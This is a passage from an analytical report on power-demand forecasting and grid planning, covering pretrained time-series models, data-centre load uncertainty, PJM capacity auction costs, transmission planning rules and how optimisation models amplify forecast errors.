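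The test data were eight years of load from PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, and a North American utility's load from 1985 to 1992. Hu and colleagues compared each day's load curve with those of the seven days before and after it, and labelled the day extreme if the difference was unusually large by a three-standard-deviation rule. This rule picks out unusual load curves whatever their cause, so it could label a public holiday extreme and might miss the middle of a two-week heat wave, because the neighbouring days would have similar curves.

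The paper's abstract reports a mean squared error 22 percent lower than that of the strongest competing model, but the results table does not support this. On the PJM data, the error is 0.95 against 0.99 for the nearest competitor, a 4 percent improvement that is smaller than the spread between repeated runs. On the utility's data, it is 0.10 against 0.11, an improvement of about 9 percent, and rounding cannot explain the gap between 9 and 22 percent. The error is about 22 percent lower only when compared with a weaker neural network on the PJM data. Weighting similar days seems to help a little, but most of the error on extreme days remains.

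Load models also depend on weather forecasts, and those made by AI models have a similar weakness. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather. Temperatures above the previous record are missing from their training data, so they may predict a temperature too close to that record. In the example above, a weather forecast of 42 degrees on a 44-degree day would make even a perfect load model's forecast 2 GW too low. Conventional weather models, which solve the physical equations of the atmosphere, also make errors, but past temperatures do not limit them in the same way.

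### Pretrained models on unfamiliar series

Forecasters can use a pretrained time-series model (also called a foundation model) "zero-shot", giving it only the recent readings of a new series, or fine-tune it by training it further on local data. Three evaluations from 2026 reach rather different conclusions about how well this works.

*Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (Za'ter and Hodge, 2026) tested how well five pretrained models forecast load, wind and solar output in Texas one day ahead at five-minute intervals. The training data came from 2017 and the test data from six separate months of 2018. The normalised errors below are the average error divided by the highest value of each series.

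| Error as a percentage of the peak | Load | Wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, zero-shot | 7.8–12.3 | 8.7–12.1 | 9.3–14.0 |
| Pretrained, fine-tuned on 20% of 2017 | 5.1–5.3 | 7.9–8.5 | 7.8–8.4 |
| Pretrained, fine-tuned on all of 2017 | 2.8–3.1 | 3.8–4.9 | 3.7–4.7 |
| Older neural networks, trained on 20% of 2017 | 8.4–9.2 | 22.7–27.4 | 22.5–27.1 |
| Older neural networks, trained on all of 2017 | 3.6–3.8 | 6.5–6.9 | 6.3–6.7 |

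Za'ter and Hodge judge the zero-shot errors far too high for running a grid. Fine-tuning on a full year of data cut the load error by about two-thirds or more. In their tables, the older networks with all the data beat the pretrained models with 20 percent of it for load, wind and solar, although they write that the pretrained models often win this comparison. The pretrained models do have an advantage when data are scarce. With about ten weeks of local readings, a fine-tuned model had a load error of about 5 percent, compared with 8 to 9 percent for the older networks.

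Pretraining also helped in places without local training data. When the researchers withheld some of the Texan load zones from training, the error of the best fine-tuned models rose only from about 2.8 percent in the training zones to just over 3 percent in the withheld ones. For one of the older networks, it rose from 3.8 to 6.2 percent. However, all the zones belong to one grid in one state, so this was a mild shift from the training data.

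Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues (2026), in *FETS Benchmark*, are much more positive about zero-shot use. They collected 54 energy datasets, mostly European, and forecast each up to three days ahead with newer pretrained models and with tree models trained and tuned on each series. They measured error as root mean squared error divided by the average of the series. Across all the data, the best pretrained model, Chronos-2, had a median error of 0.472 when given weather forecasts and calendar information, compared with 0.611 for XGBoost. For load alone, the error was 0.038 for Chronos-2, or roughly 4 percent of average load, and 0.063 for XGBoost.

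The third evaluation, *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (Kaas, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), forecasts net load four days ahead on 200 German low-voltage feeders, the local cables that each supply a few dozen homes. Chronos-2, which was not trained on these feeders, had the lowest typical error, 3.84 kW, compared with 4.18 kW for the best model trained on them. But during consumption peaks, the error of Chronos-2 was 7.30 kW.

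Larger loads naturally bring larger errors in kilowatts, which makes that near-doubling less alarming. The study also counted a peak whenever the hourly average exceeded 40 percent of the feeder's maximum, which happened about 16 percent of the time, so these peaks were more like busy evenings than emergencies. The results on missed peaks are more useful. Chronos-2's central forecast missed 28 percent of the peak readings, and 21 percent of the peaks it predicted did not occur. Using the model's upper estimate, which load should exceed only 5 percent of the time, cut the misses to 2 percent but made 62 percent of the predicted peaks false. As Kaas and colleagues point out, false peaks would lead a planner to overinvest, and missed peaks would lead them to underinvest.

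### Why the three evaluations disagree

The different error measures do not explain the gap between Texas and the other two studies, because converting the figures to the same basis makes the Texas result look worse. If a zone's average load is 60 percent of its peak, the best zero-shot model in Texas had a root mean squared error of about 21 percent of average load.

The Texan zero-shot test had no weather data, but this explains little of the gap for load. In the FETS benchmark, Chronos-2 had a median load error of 0.041 without weather and calendar inputs and 0.038 with them. The inputs reduced the error much more for wind and solar output, from 0.562 to 0.347. Weather data also mattered on the German feeders, many of which have solar panels. Without them, Chronos-2's error rose to 4.81 kW, higher than that of the best trained model with weather data.

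The Texan study also used older models, but this too seems to be only a small part of the explanation. Kaas and colleagues tested both Chronos-2 and its predecessor, Chronos-Bolt, which the Texan study also used. Without weather data, Chronos-2's error was only 6 percent lower than Chronos-Bolt's.

The length of the recent history given to the models probably matters most. Za'ter and Hodge supplied a history twice as long as the forecast period, or as much as the model could take if that was less. At five-minute intervals, this was about two days at most, and less than one day for the smallest model. Readings from only a Thursday and a Friday give little indication that demand will be lower on Saturday. The German study supplied two weeks of readings, and the FETS benchmark supplied between one and twelve weeks. Obermeier and colleagues found that errors kept falling until the history reached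 about three weeks. Fine-tuning on a year of Texan data would supply much of the missing information about weekly patterns and local habits, which fits the large gains from fine-tuning.

In the FETS benchmark, however, fine-tuning raised Chronos-2's median error on load from 0.038 to 0.140. Obermeier and colleagues fine-tuned the model on one series at a time, while its developers recommend using roughly a hundred series or more. The fine-tuned version won more individual comparisons than any other model but failed badly in others. A utility that fine-tunes a model should therefore test the new version against the original on recent data before switching.

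None of the three evaluations tested much distribution shift. At 15-minute intervals, each FETS test period lasts about 47 days, too short to include many rare events. Obermeier and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model could use the recent readings it receives to handle changing conditions, but they did not test this systematically. The Texan data end in 2018 and contain nothing like the winter storm of February 2021. Even for the fourth day, the German study used weather forecasts made only one to three hours ahead, so real four-day forecasts would probably be less accurate. The FETS benchmark was stricter, using only weather forecasts issued at least nine hours before the load forecast began.

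A model that ranks well on one dataset may not rank well on another. *REAL-E* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 models on two older datasets and on German and French electricity generation, where the links between energy sources change more over time. The average error of four models that use the transformer, the design behind many pretrained models, rose from 0.117 to 0.215. The changing links may explain only part of this increase, because the datasets also differ in other ways, including that the new ones cover generation. The ranking of the models also changed. One network that represents the links between series as a graph had the fourth-highest error on the older electricity data and the lowest on the German data.

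### Why adaptation helps operators more than planners

When the relation between a model's inputs and the quantity it forecasts changes, the simplest remedy is to retrain the model often, so that the training data include the new behaviour. Online adaptation adjusts the model more frequently, after every new reading or every day. In a basic version, the control room keeps a running correction to its forecasts and adds 30 percent of the latest error to that correction each day.

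Suppose a model corrects its load forecast each day by 30% of the previous day's error and keeps its earlier corrections. If a lockdown lowers load by 5 GW for several months, the forecast is 5 GW too high on the first day, 3.5 GW too high on the second and only 0.4 GW too high on the eighth. The same rule does badly in a two-day heat wave that raises load by 5 GW. The forecast is 5 GW too low on the first day and 3.5 GW too low on the second. On the third day the weather is back to normal, but the correction remains, so the forecast is about 2.5 GW too high. Hu and colleagues argue that in extreme events generally, new readings are often too few and too late for reliable updates. Their few-shot method avoids the wait by looking for similar days in the past, if there are any.

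Planners wait years to find out whether a long-term forecast was accurate. Annual updates can show early that demand is diverging from the forecast, and they improve the next one, but they come too late for a power station already under construction. Few-shot methods do not help much either, since no past evening resembles one in 2036 with millions of electric cars charging.

Physical constraints are more useful over long periods, but a modeller has to choose them carefully. A rule that load must never fall as the temperature rises above 30 degrees would not correct the tree forecast in the earlier example, because a flat forecast satisfies it. A better option is to fit a straight line for temperature first and then train the trees only on the residuals, which raises the forecast for 44 degrees to 54 GW. The modeller can also use the stock of appliances to set an upper limit, since ten million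 air conditioners of 1 kW each cannot add more than 10 GW.

An operator can treat the number of air conditioners as fixed for the coming week, but a planner has to forecast it, along with incomes, prices and building standards. The physics of an air conditioner will be the same in 2036, but a model constraint based on it will be only as accurate as the forecast of how many air conditioners there are.

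### What the Turkish projection to 2050 assumes

Gulaydin and Mourshed's projection that Turkey's residential demand will reach 116.7 TWh in 2050, 78 percent more than in 2023, shows what a long-range machine-learned forecast has to assume. Their random forest learned how demand relates to population, economic output, households and weather. To use it for 2050, they had to supply values for all of these inputs and assume that the relation, P(y|x), would stay the same for 27 years. They tested its forecasts no more than two years ahead.

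Population and output follow five international scenarios of social and economic development. The number of households in each province follows a straight line fitted to data from 2014 to 2024. Temperatures come from one run of one climate model under a low-emissions pathway, so the projection does not cover a hotter future. Only population and output vary between scenarios, and the five totals for 2050 are close together, from 113.4 to 120.9 TWh. The published margin of ±2.9 TWh is the standard deviation of these totals, so it does not include the model's error or uncertainty about household numbers, the climate or changes in behaviour.

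Using a random forest adds the less obvious assumption that no province's demand will exceed the highest in the training data, because a forest cannot predict above that value. Pooling the provinces partly gets around this, since a growing province can come to resemble a larger one already in the data, but Istanbul is already the largest. It used 12.8 TWh in 2023, and the forest's output for it departed noticeably from the observed trend. Gulaydin and Mourshed attribute this to Istanbul's unusual size, and a forest's inability to predict above its training range would produce the same problem.

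The projections for Istanbul come from a neural network instead of the random forest. The network had larger errors in testing, but it was chosen because its projections looked more coherent and plausible. In the middle scenario, it projects 22.4 TWh for the province in 2050, which makes Istanbul the source of almost a fifth of the projected national growth.

Forecast demand in some of the other large provinces grows in steps. In the middle scenario Ankara's demand is about 5.6 TWh in both 2025 and 2030, jumps to 7.0 TWh in 2035 and then hardly changes until 2050. In another scenario the jump comes five years later. Antalya's demand rises by 41 percent between 2025 and 2030 but by only 14 percent over the next twenty years, which the researchers suggest may mean that demand is saturating or population is levelling off. The slowdown could equally come from the forest moving the province from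 one group of training examples to the next. A grid company that relied on these forecasts would reinforce Ankara's network for a surge in the early 2030s that may only be a product of the method.

Gulaydin and Mourshed compare their results with Turkey's national energy plan, which gives 85.6 TWh for 2035, slightly below their range of 88.4 to 91.5 TWh. They take the agreement as support for their model, but the plan is also a forecast, and both could be wrong in the same direction if they miss the same change.

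Electric cars are one such possible change. They made up 1.2 percent of Turkey's vehicles in 2023, too few to affect the training data, and the projection leaves out their future growth. Five million of them, each charging 2,000 kWh a year at home, would add 10 TWh to annual demand, more than three times the published margin. Rooftop solar, which the projection also omits for lack of provincial data, would reduce demand from the grid. A planner using these results should add separate forecasts for both and also vary the household trend and the climate.

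## Data centres and other large loads that may never be built

A data centre for artificial intelligence can need nearly a gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, and the developer either builds it or doesn't. In a region with a handful of such projects, one company's change of mind can make the forecast wrong by the output of a power station. Electric cars carry less of this risk because each household adds only a little demand, so a planner who gets the average rate of purchase about right will also get the total about right.

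### Why methods built on smooth growth fail

A trend line or a learned model assumes, roughly, that future load will come from many customers who behave much like past ones. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*, explain why large AI data centres do not fit this assumption. Their load arrives in large steps at a few substations, and because the sites cluster, errors in predicting where and when they will open do not average out. Their growth also depends on how fast people adopt AI and how efficient the hardware becomes, and past load records contain almost no information about either.

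A data centre can often open within 12 to 24 months, while new power stations and lines typically take three to seven years. The planner may therefore have to commit money before the developer does. Even a firm project can change size. Meta announced its Hyperion campus in Louisiana at 2 GW in December 2024 and expanded the plan to 5 GW in 2026.

Ohio has an unusually clear record of how many data-centre requests lead to binding agreements. According to Cohen, Beyer and Shwisberg's *Planning for Uncertain Data Center Demand*, the utility AEP Ohio reported 30,000 MW of pending data-centre requests in 2024, enough to more than triple its peak load. The utility then required increasingly firm financial commitments. About 13,000 MW went on to engineering studies, and customers signed binding agreements for only 5,600 MW, according to *Better Load Forecasting Essential to Meeting Data Center Demand,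 Protecting Ratepayers* (2026), a statement by EPSA, a trade association of power producers. A forecast that counted all the original requests would have included more than five times the load that customers eventually committed to.

Some of the missing load was probably counted more than once, because developers can request power for the same project in several places. Suppose a developer wants one 500 MW campus and applies to three utilities. If each utility counts the request in full, their forecasts add up to 1,500 MW. If each counts one-third of it, the total is right, but every local forecast is wrong. Two utilities will get no new load, and the other will get 500 MW after planning for 167. Removing duplicates corrects the regional total, which is what matters for power stations, but a planner deciding where to build a line still needs to know which site the developer will choose.

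### Projects as yes-or-no events

A planner can treat each project as a yes-or-no event with a probability. Take ten projects of 500 MW, each with a 40 percent chance of going ahead:

expected load = 10 × 0.4 × 500 = 2,000 MW

standard deviation = 500 × √(10 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 775 MW

The standard deviation measures how far the outcome typically falls from the expected load. This formula assumes that the projects are independent, meaning that whether one goes ahead has no bearing on the others. Even then, exactly four projects go ahead only one time in four. If the same expected load came from 5,000 possible customers of 1 MW each, the standard deviation would be only about 35 MW, so planners can usually ignore this uncertainty for ordinary customers.

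Data-centre projects are unlikely to be independent, since a fall in AI investment would affect many of them at once. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, and each project has a 60 percent chance of being built in a boom and a 20 percent chance in a slump. Each project's overall chance is still 40 percent, but the range of total load that might be built is much wider than if the projects were independent.

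| | Independent projects | Shared boom or slump |
|---|---|---|
| Expected load | 2,000 MW | 2,000 MW |
| Standard deviation | 775 MW | 1,225 MW |
| Chance of 500 MW or less | 5% | 19% |
| Chance of exactly 2,000 MW | 25% | 10% |
| Chance of 3,500 MW or more | 5% | 19% |

More generally, if ρ is the correlation between any two projects, the standard deviation is:

500 × √(10 × 0.4 × 0.6 × (1 + 9ρ))

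In the boom-or-slump example, the correlation between projects, ρ, is one-sixth. Splitting the load among more, smaller projects does not reduce the uncertainty much when a common cause affects them all. With 100 projects of 50 MW, the standard deviation of the total load built would be about 245 MW if the projects were independent, but about 1,025 MW if they all faced the same boom or slump.

The 40 percent is itself uncertain. A utility could train a model on past requests to estimate each project's chance of being built, but it would have few completed cases to learn from. If 8 of 20 past projects went ahead, the standard error of the estimated 40 percent is about 11 percentage points. If all 20 date from a boom, the utility can learn very little from them about a slump.

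### Four rules for building power lines

Dong, Talkington and Xie (2026), in *Transmission Expansion with Large, Discrete Data Center Realization Uncertainty*, tested what a planner should do with such probabilities. Their model decides how much capacity to add to existing power lines before anybody knows which data centres will go ahead. It then calculates how much demand the grid would fail to serve under each combination of projects. The yearly cost is:

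total cost = cost of added line capacity + $10,000 × expected unserved energy (MWh)

The $10,000 is the assumed value of lost load, the cost to customers of each megawatt-hour not supplied. The model leaves out the cost of generating power.

The researchers compared four planning rules:

- **Build for all:** assume that every project will go ahead.
- **Screen by threshold:** include projects whose probability reaches a set level, such as 50 percent, and ignore the rest.
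- **Weight by probability:** consider every combination and minimise the expected total cost.
- **Prepare for the worst:** minimise the cost under the most damaging combination, however unlikely it is.

The main test used a simplified 21-node network of the US Mid-Atlantic with seven possible data centres of 3,000 MW each, which gives 128 combinations of built and unbuilt projects. In one example, five projects each had an 80 percent chance of being built, and the other two, at nodes 1 and 10, each had a 10 percent chance. The screening rule ignored those two.

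| Rule | Investment ($m a year) | Unserved, five likely projects (MWh) | Unserved, likely projects + node 10 (MWh) | Unserved, likely projects + node 1 (MWh) | Unserved, all seven (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build for all | 43.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Screen by threshold | 3.33 | 0 | 8,991 | 121,198 | 132,570 |
| Weight by probability | 18.52 | 0 | 2,685 | 5,555 | 12,956 |

Screening saves $40 million a year compared with building for every project. But if the project at node 1 is built along with the five likely ones, the unserved energy costs about $1.2 billion a year at the assumed value of lost load. A 10 percent chance of that loss is an expected cost of about $120 million a year, three times the saving. Weighting by probability costs $15 million a year more than screening and avoids 95 percent of the loss.

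To see what happens when a planner gets the probabilities wrong, Dong and colleagues repeated the exercise with 397 sets of probabilities, in which each project's chance of being built was 10, 30, 50 or 80 percent. They made a plan with each set and evaluated it against every other set, which gave 157,212 pairs. In this network, planning for the worst case produced the same plan as assuming every project would be built.

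| Rule | Average cost, right probabilities ($m) | Average cost, wrong probabilities ($m) | Unserved energy, right (MWh) | Unserved energy, wrong (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight by probability | 31.1 | 37.2 | 474 | 1,084 |
| Build for all / prepare for the worst | 43.6 | 43.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Screen at 30% | 72.7 | 217.5 | 4,442 | 18,918 |
| Screen at 50% | 219.7 | 446.6 | 20,317 | 43,013 |
| Screen at 80% | 499.1 | 701.4 | 49,158 | 69,384 |

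When the probabilities are right, weighting is bound to have the lowest average cost, as the researchers acknowledge, because it minimises the same cost that the test measures. The test with wrong probabilities is more informative, and weighting still had the lowest average cost there. It beat building for all in 82 percent of the pairs. When at least one project's probability was off by more than 50 percentage points, weighting's average cost rose to $38.5 million, still below the $43.6 million for building for all.

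The second test used a standard 24-node network with seven projects of 200 MW. Weighting by probability cost $52.4 million a year when the probabilities were right and $70.1 million when they were wrong. Preparing for the worst cost $77.9 million, and building for every project cost $81.0 million. These two cautious rules gave different plans because the most damaging combination did not include every project. An additional data centre can sometimes relieve a crowded line by drawing power in the opposite direction, so assuming that every project will go ahead is not always safe. The plan that built for every project left an average of 692 MWh a year unserved, compared with 113 MWh for the plan that prepared for the worst.

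Screening looks very poor in these tests mainly because the model lets data centres connect before the grid is ready and then prices the resulting shortages at $10,000 per MWh. Dong and colleagues also calculated how much a planner would spend on lines later, once it was clear which projects had gone ahead. On the main network with the right probabilities, screening at 80 percent costs $7.6 million a year at first and an expected $7.9 million in later additions, or about $15 million in total, compared with $28 million for weighting. Screening may therefore be cheaper if a utility can make late projects wait for their lines, though the study does not estimate what the waiting would cost.

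The study also assumes that projects are independent. If each of the seven had a 50 percent chance of going ahead, all of them would do so less than 1 percent of the time. If that 50 percent were an average of 80 percent in a boom and 20 percent in an equally likely slump, all seven would go ahead about 10 percent of the time. A plan based on the lower figure would allow too little for a boom. The tests with wrong probabilities do not fully cover this problem, because they keep the assumption of independence and average over errors in both directions, whereas a planner in a boom might be too optimistic about every project at once.

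The results apply to power lines and should not be extended to power stations. In the main test, line capacity for all seven projects, 21,000 MW in total, cost only $43.6 million a year because the network already had enough generation and only some existing lines needed reinforcing. Building power stations for 21,000 MW of load that might not appear would cost far more, so building for all seven projects would be much harder to justify.

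### How forecasters estimate data-centre load

Forecasters can start from national totals or from individual projects. Walton (2026), in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*, reports that the energy research firm BloombergNEF's base forecast for US data-centre demand is about 118 GW by 2030 and 207 GW by 2033. Because the model is based on chips, and a chip can run in only one place, duplicate grid requests do not inflate the total. But a utility cannot tell from the total which substation to reinforce.

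Goldman Sachs expects US data-centre demand to rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027, according to EPSA's statement. The bank also estimates that only 50 to 60 percent of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years will open on time. For a thirty-year plan, a delay is less serious than a cancellation, but it matters a great deal if customers are paying for capacity in a particular year.

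Utilities and grid operators usually start by assessing individual projects. Dong and colleagues describe how the New Jersey utility PSE&G judges each project's chances by whether the developer controls the site, how complex construction is and whether equipment is available. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT's Batch Zero process uses the maturity of a project's studies and the developer's commitments to decide which large loads advance to system-wide transmission studies. This resembles the screening rule and should remove many speculative requests, but the plan then leaves out any project that falls just short of the requirements, even if it has a fair chance of going ahead.

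PJM, the largest US grid operator, relies on utilities to submit large-load adjustments, which it adds to its forecast. It is introducing a new vetting process for these adjustments in its 2027 forecast. Charles River Associates' *Review of Data Center Forecast Methodology* (2026), a consultant's review for PJM, both evaluates individual projects and models the growth of AI and the supply of chips and critical materials. The aim is to produce hourly load profiles for 2027 to 2047.

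Over a long horizon, forecasts of data-centre demand depend heavily on assumptions about AI adoption. In an August draft forecast by Charles River Associates, data-centre power needs grew by 17 percent a year until 2032 and by 3 percent a year afterwards, before supply constraints were applied. The draft assumed that 90 percent of people would use AI personally by around 2032 and that work-related use would reach the same level by around 2041. If growth slowed in 2034 instead of 2032, demand would be about 29 percent higher in every year from then on.

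### What forecast data centres added to PJM's auction costs

PJM normally buys capacity three years ahead, in an auction based on its demand forecast. The clearing price applies to all the capacity bought, so a higher forecast can raise payments to existing power stations as well as new ones. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) gives the clearing price as $28.92 per MW per day for 2024/25 and $269.92 for the following year. For 2028/29 it was $325, the highest the rules allowed.

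PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated in January 2026 that data centres accounted for $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the December 2025 auction, the trade news site Utility Dive reported. About $6.2 billion of that was for data centres not yet built. Over three auctions, forecast load above the existing level added $21.3 billion, or 45 percent of the total cost.

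The monitor updated its estimate after the July 2026 auction. Utility Dive reports the new figures as $6.3 billion, or 38 percent, of another $16.4 billion auction, and $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of the total over four auctions. The $29.4 billion includes existing data centres, so subtracting the earlier $21.3 billion from it does not give the cost of forecast load in the latest auction.

Data centres accounted for a smaller share of total wholesale power costs, which include energy as well as capacity. The monitor put that share at an estimated 9 percent for the first part of 2026, when the total had risen by 46 percent to $56.7 billion (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*).

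The auction figures measure the cost of including data centres at all, not the cost of a bad forecast. If the projects go ahead, PJM will need the capacity, although other customers may object to sharing the cost. If only half go ahead, the wasted money could be above or below half the total, because price does not rise evenly with demand. The price was already at its cap and supply was short, so a slightly lower forecast might not have reduced the price at all. PJM (2026) also points out that the auction total does not equal the full cost to customers, because some buyers have their own supply or separate contracts and do not pay the clearing price.

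The disputed part of the forecast comes from the utilities' adjustments, and none of the evidence on these costs links them to a machine-learned model. Better software for forecasting ordinary load would not solve the problem, because the main uncertainty is which projects will go ahead.

### Are the forecasts inflated?

In *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025), the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, a consumer advocate, objected that utilities' adjustments for 2028 added up to 32 GW, about as much growth as forecasters then expected for the whole country. At roughly $30 billion per gigawatt, data centres on that scale would cost about $960 billion. Checking a regional forecast against national demand and investment can reveal double counting that no single utility would notice.

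National forecasts have since risen, which weakens the objection somewhat. Growth of 32 GW in PJM alone by 2028 still looks high beside Goldman's forecast that the whole country will add 35 GW between 2025 and 2027, but it is more plausible if BloombergNEF is right about 118 GW nationally by 2030. Critics have made similar complaints about Ohio. Canary Media's *Questionable data center forecasts are driving up Ohio power bills* links ambitious data-centre plans there to pressure on utility bills.

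PJM's planners have good reason to fear a shortage. The *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* shows that PJM's auction for that year secured 6,517 MW less than the reliability requirement, leaving a reserve margin of 14.4 percent against a target of 20 percent. PJM blames surging data-centre load and supply-chain problems. Its next auction also fell short. If planners wait for every developer to sign a contract, there may not be enough time to build the power stations.

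But the shortfall also depends on the forecast. PJM planned a "backstop" purchase of 6,800 MW to cover the gap. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) cites analysts who say the purchase could be as small as 630 MW after utilities lowered their large-load forecasts. The reduction is about 91 percent of the planned purchase, but only about 4 percent of PJM's total capacity requirement for 2027/28. A modest error in the total demand forecast can therefore create or remove most of an apparent shortage.

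Uncertain demand forecasts can also discourage the investment needed to relieve a real shortage. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* argues that new power stations are unattractive to investors partly because nobody knows how much data-centre load will appear. High auction prices should attract new supply, but investors may hold back if they think the forecast demand behind those prices won't materialise. Possible changes to the market's rules add to their doubts.

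The timing of the next auction has intensified the dispute. In August 2026, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel urged PJM to prevent excessive prices, noting the new vetting process and growing local resistance to data centres (*Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030*, 2026). PJM usually finishes its forecast in February, so an auction in December would come before the vetted figures are ready. Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026) reports that in November, state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay the auction until it removed data centres from the forecast. They argued that going ahead would threaten reliability and could needlessly cost consumers billions.

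Data centres that open will still need power, even if the forecast leaves them out. The monitor proposes that data centres contract for their own generation or buy capacity in separate auctions under 15-year contracts. This would protect other customers from paying for capacity to meet demand that never appears. Reliability would then depend on whether data centres could connect without securing enough supply.

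Congress is considering a more limited response, the *Load Forecasting Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Congressman Menendez's office says in *Menendez and Balderson Applaud Advancement of Key Grid Reliability Bill* that it would promote more accurate and transparent utility forecasting, with greater oversight. EPSA supports the bill, arguing that better forecasts can separate real demand from speculative or duplicate requests. Its members also have a commercial interest, since they need to know where new power stations will find customers. The House passed the bill on 15 September 2026, but the Senate must also approve it before it can become law.

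## How optimisation models pass on and enlarge forecast errors

A capacity expansion model computes the cheapest plan for the demand figures it is given, even if they include data centres that nobody will build. An error in those figures can change the plan a great deal and its cost very little, or the other way round.

### A small planning model

Suppose a planner can build two kinds of power station. Baseload plants are expensive to build but cheap to run, and peakers are cheap to build but expensive to run. The planner has to choose B, the megawatts of baseload, and P, the megawatts of peakers. As a linear programme, the problem is:

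minimise 260,000 B + 80,000 P + Σ (40 bₜ + 100 pₜ)

subject to, in every hour t:

bₜ + pₜ = Dₜ

0 ≤ bₜ ≤ B

0 ≤ pₜ ≤ P

The top line is the cost of the system in dollars a year. Each megawatt of baseload costs $260,000 a year and each megawatt of peakers $80,000, even if the plant never runs. The sum adds the running costs over all 8,760 hours, at $40 a megawatt-hour for baseload and $100 for peakers. The output of each in hour t is bₜ and pₜ. The equation requires total output to equal forecast demand, Dₜ, in every hour. The last two lines limit the output of each kind of plant to its capacity.

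National models add storage, power lines, emission limits and thousands of other choices, but most have this structure. Forecast demand enters only as a fixed number, and the cost line includes no penalty for errors in that forecast.

### The right annual total with the wrong shape

Baseload becomes the cheaper choice once a plant runs for enough hours, h, to make up for its higher construction cost:

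80,000 + 100h = 260,000 + 40h, so h = 3,000

Planners call this comparison a screening curve. Baseload plants should meet demand that lasts more than 3,000 hours a year, and peakers should meet the rest. In the following example, the forecast has exactly the right annual energy, 8.22 TWh, but is too flat.

| Hours a year | Actual demand (MW) | Forecast demand (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 800 | 850 |
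| 2,400 | 1,200 | 1,090 |
| 360 | 1,500 | 1,400 |

The cheapest plan for the actual demand is 800 MW of baseload and 700 MW of peakers, because demand exceeds 800 MW for only 2,760 hours. The model's plan based on the forecast is 850 MW of baseload and 550 MW of peakers. The forecast's MAPE is about 7 percent, lower than DemandCast's average of 9.2 percent.

The 50 MW of unnecessary baseload costs only $0.7 million a year more than peakers would have, about 0.1 percent of the system's annual cost of $666 million. The shortage is far more costly, because the system is 100 MW short for 360 hours a year and fails to supply 36,000 MWh. At a value of lost load of $10,000 per MWh, the figure in the data-centre transmission study, customers lose $360 million. Another 100 MW of peakers would have prevented this for less than $12 million a year.

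A reserve margin would hide the mistake. If the planner adds 10 percent to the forecast peak of 1,400 MW, the system has 1,540 MW and can meet the actual peak of 1,500 MW. But that leaves only 40 MW to cover breakdowns, while the planner believes there are 140 MW.

### Why small changes flip the plan

In the example, the 400 MW of demand between 800 and 1,200 MW lasts 2,760 hours, just under the threshold above which baseload is cheaper. If the forecaster expects it to last 250 hours longer, annual energy rises by only 1.2 percent, but baseload becomes cheaper for all 400 MW, and its capacity in the cheapest plan jumps from 800 to 1,200 MW. Lowering baseload's construction cost by 6 percent has the same effect. All 400 MW have the same running hours and costs, so a linear model switches them to baseload at once.

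If the longer hours turn out to be wrong, the extra baseload costs $5.8 million a year, or 0.9 percent of the total. The two options cost almost the same, which is why the plan changed and why the wrong choice adds so little cost. When the recommended plan changes completely between two runs, a planner should check the difference in cost before worrying.

Researchers describe the plans that cost nearly the same as a near-optimal space. *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility* (2023) defines it as every plan x that satisfies two conditions:

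Ax ≤ b and cx ≤ (1 + ε) c*

Here Ax ≤ b stands for all the constraints, cx is the cost of the plan, c* is the lowest possible cost and ε is the extra cost the planner will accept, 5 percent in that study. In the two-plant example, an ε of 1 percent allows from about 780 to 1,205 MW of baseload. This range extends further above the least-cost amount than below it, because replacing baseload that runs all year with peakers quickly becomes expensive, while extra baseload costs little as long as it runs for close to 3,000 hours.

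To find near-optimal plans in a large model, analysts usually start from the cheapest plan and search for designs that differ from it as much as possible within a cost limit. *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (2019) recommends looking for "must-haves", the investments that appear in every near-optimal plan, and "must-avoids", which appear in none. A must-have is safer to build early than an investment that appears only in the cheapest plan. However, *ORACLE* (2025) maps the whole near-optimal space of a Swiss model and finds that existing search methods leave significant parts of it unexplored. An investment may therefore look like a must-have only because the search missed the plans without it.

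Different models also produce plans with similar costs. In *Process and Policy Insights from an Intercomparison* (2024), which compares open capacity expansion models, the plans for a given scenario generally cost within about 10 percent of each other. That is reassuring about the budget, but very different power systems can have costs that close.

### Why the cheapest-looking option tends to disappoint

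An optimisation model selects the options with the lowest estimated costs, so it tends to select options whose costs have been underestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even when each estimate is unbiased.

The online entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes a simple case in which three options are equally good and the error in each estimate follows a bell curve. On average, the option with the best estimate turns out 0.85 standard deviations worse than estimated. If three technologies all cost $100 per MWh and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $10, the lowest estimate will average $91.50, and the planner should expect to overspend by $8.50 per MWh.

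The disappointment is smaller when one option is much better than the others, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to some of the paper's numbers. Energy planners often choose between options with similar costs, where the disappointment is larger. They can reduce it by moving each estimate towards the average for comparable projects, and moving it further when there is less evidence behind it. A new technology with no completed plants would then need a large apparent advantage to be chosen.

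### Comparing the models with what happened

In a look-back test, researchers run a planning model over past years and compare its plan with what the country built. *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?* (Trutnevyte, 2016) did this for British electricity from 1990 to 2014. The real system's cumulative costs differed from the cheapest plan's by 9 to 23 percent, depending on the assumptions about technology, costs, demand and discounting. A search for plans within 5 percent of the lowest cost, a common limit, would have excluded what happened.

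Governments and companies had aims besides low cost and did not know future fuel prices, so the gap is not simply waste. Still, it means a planner should not use a least-cost model to predict what other companies will build.

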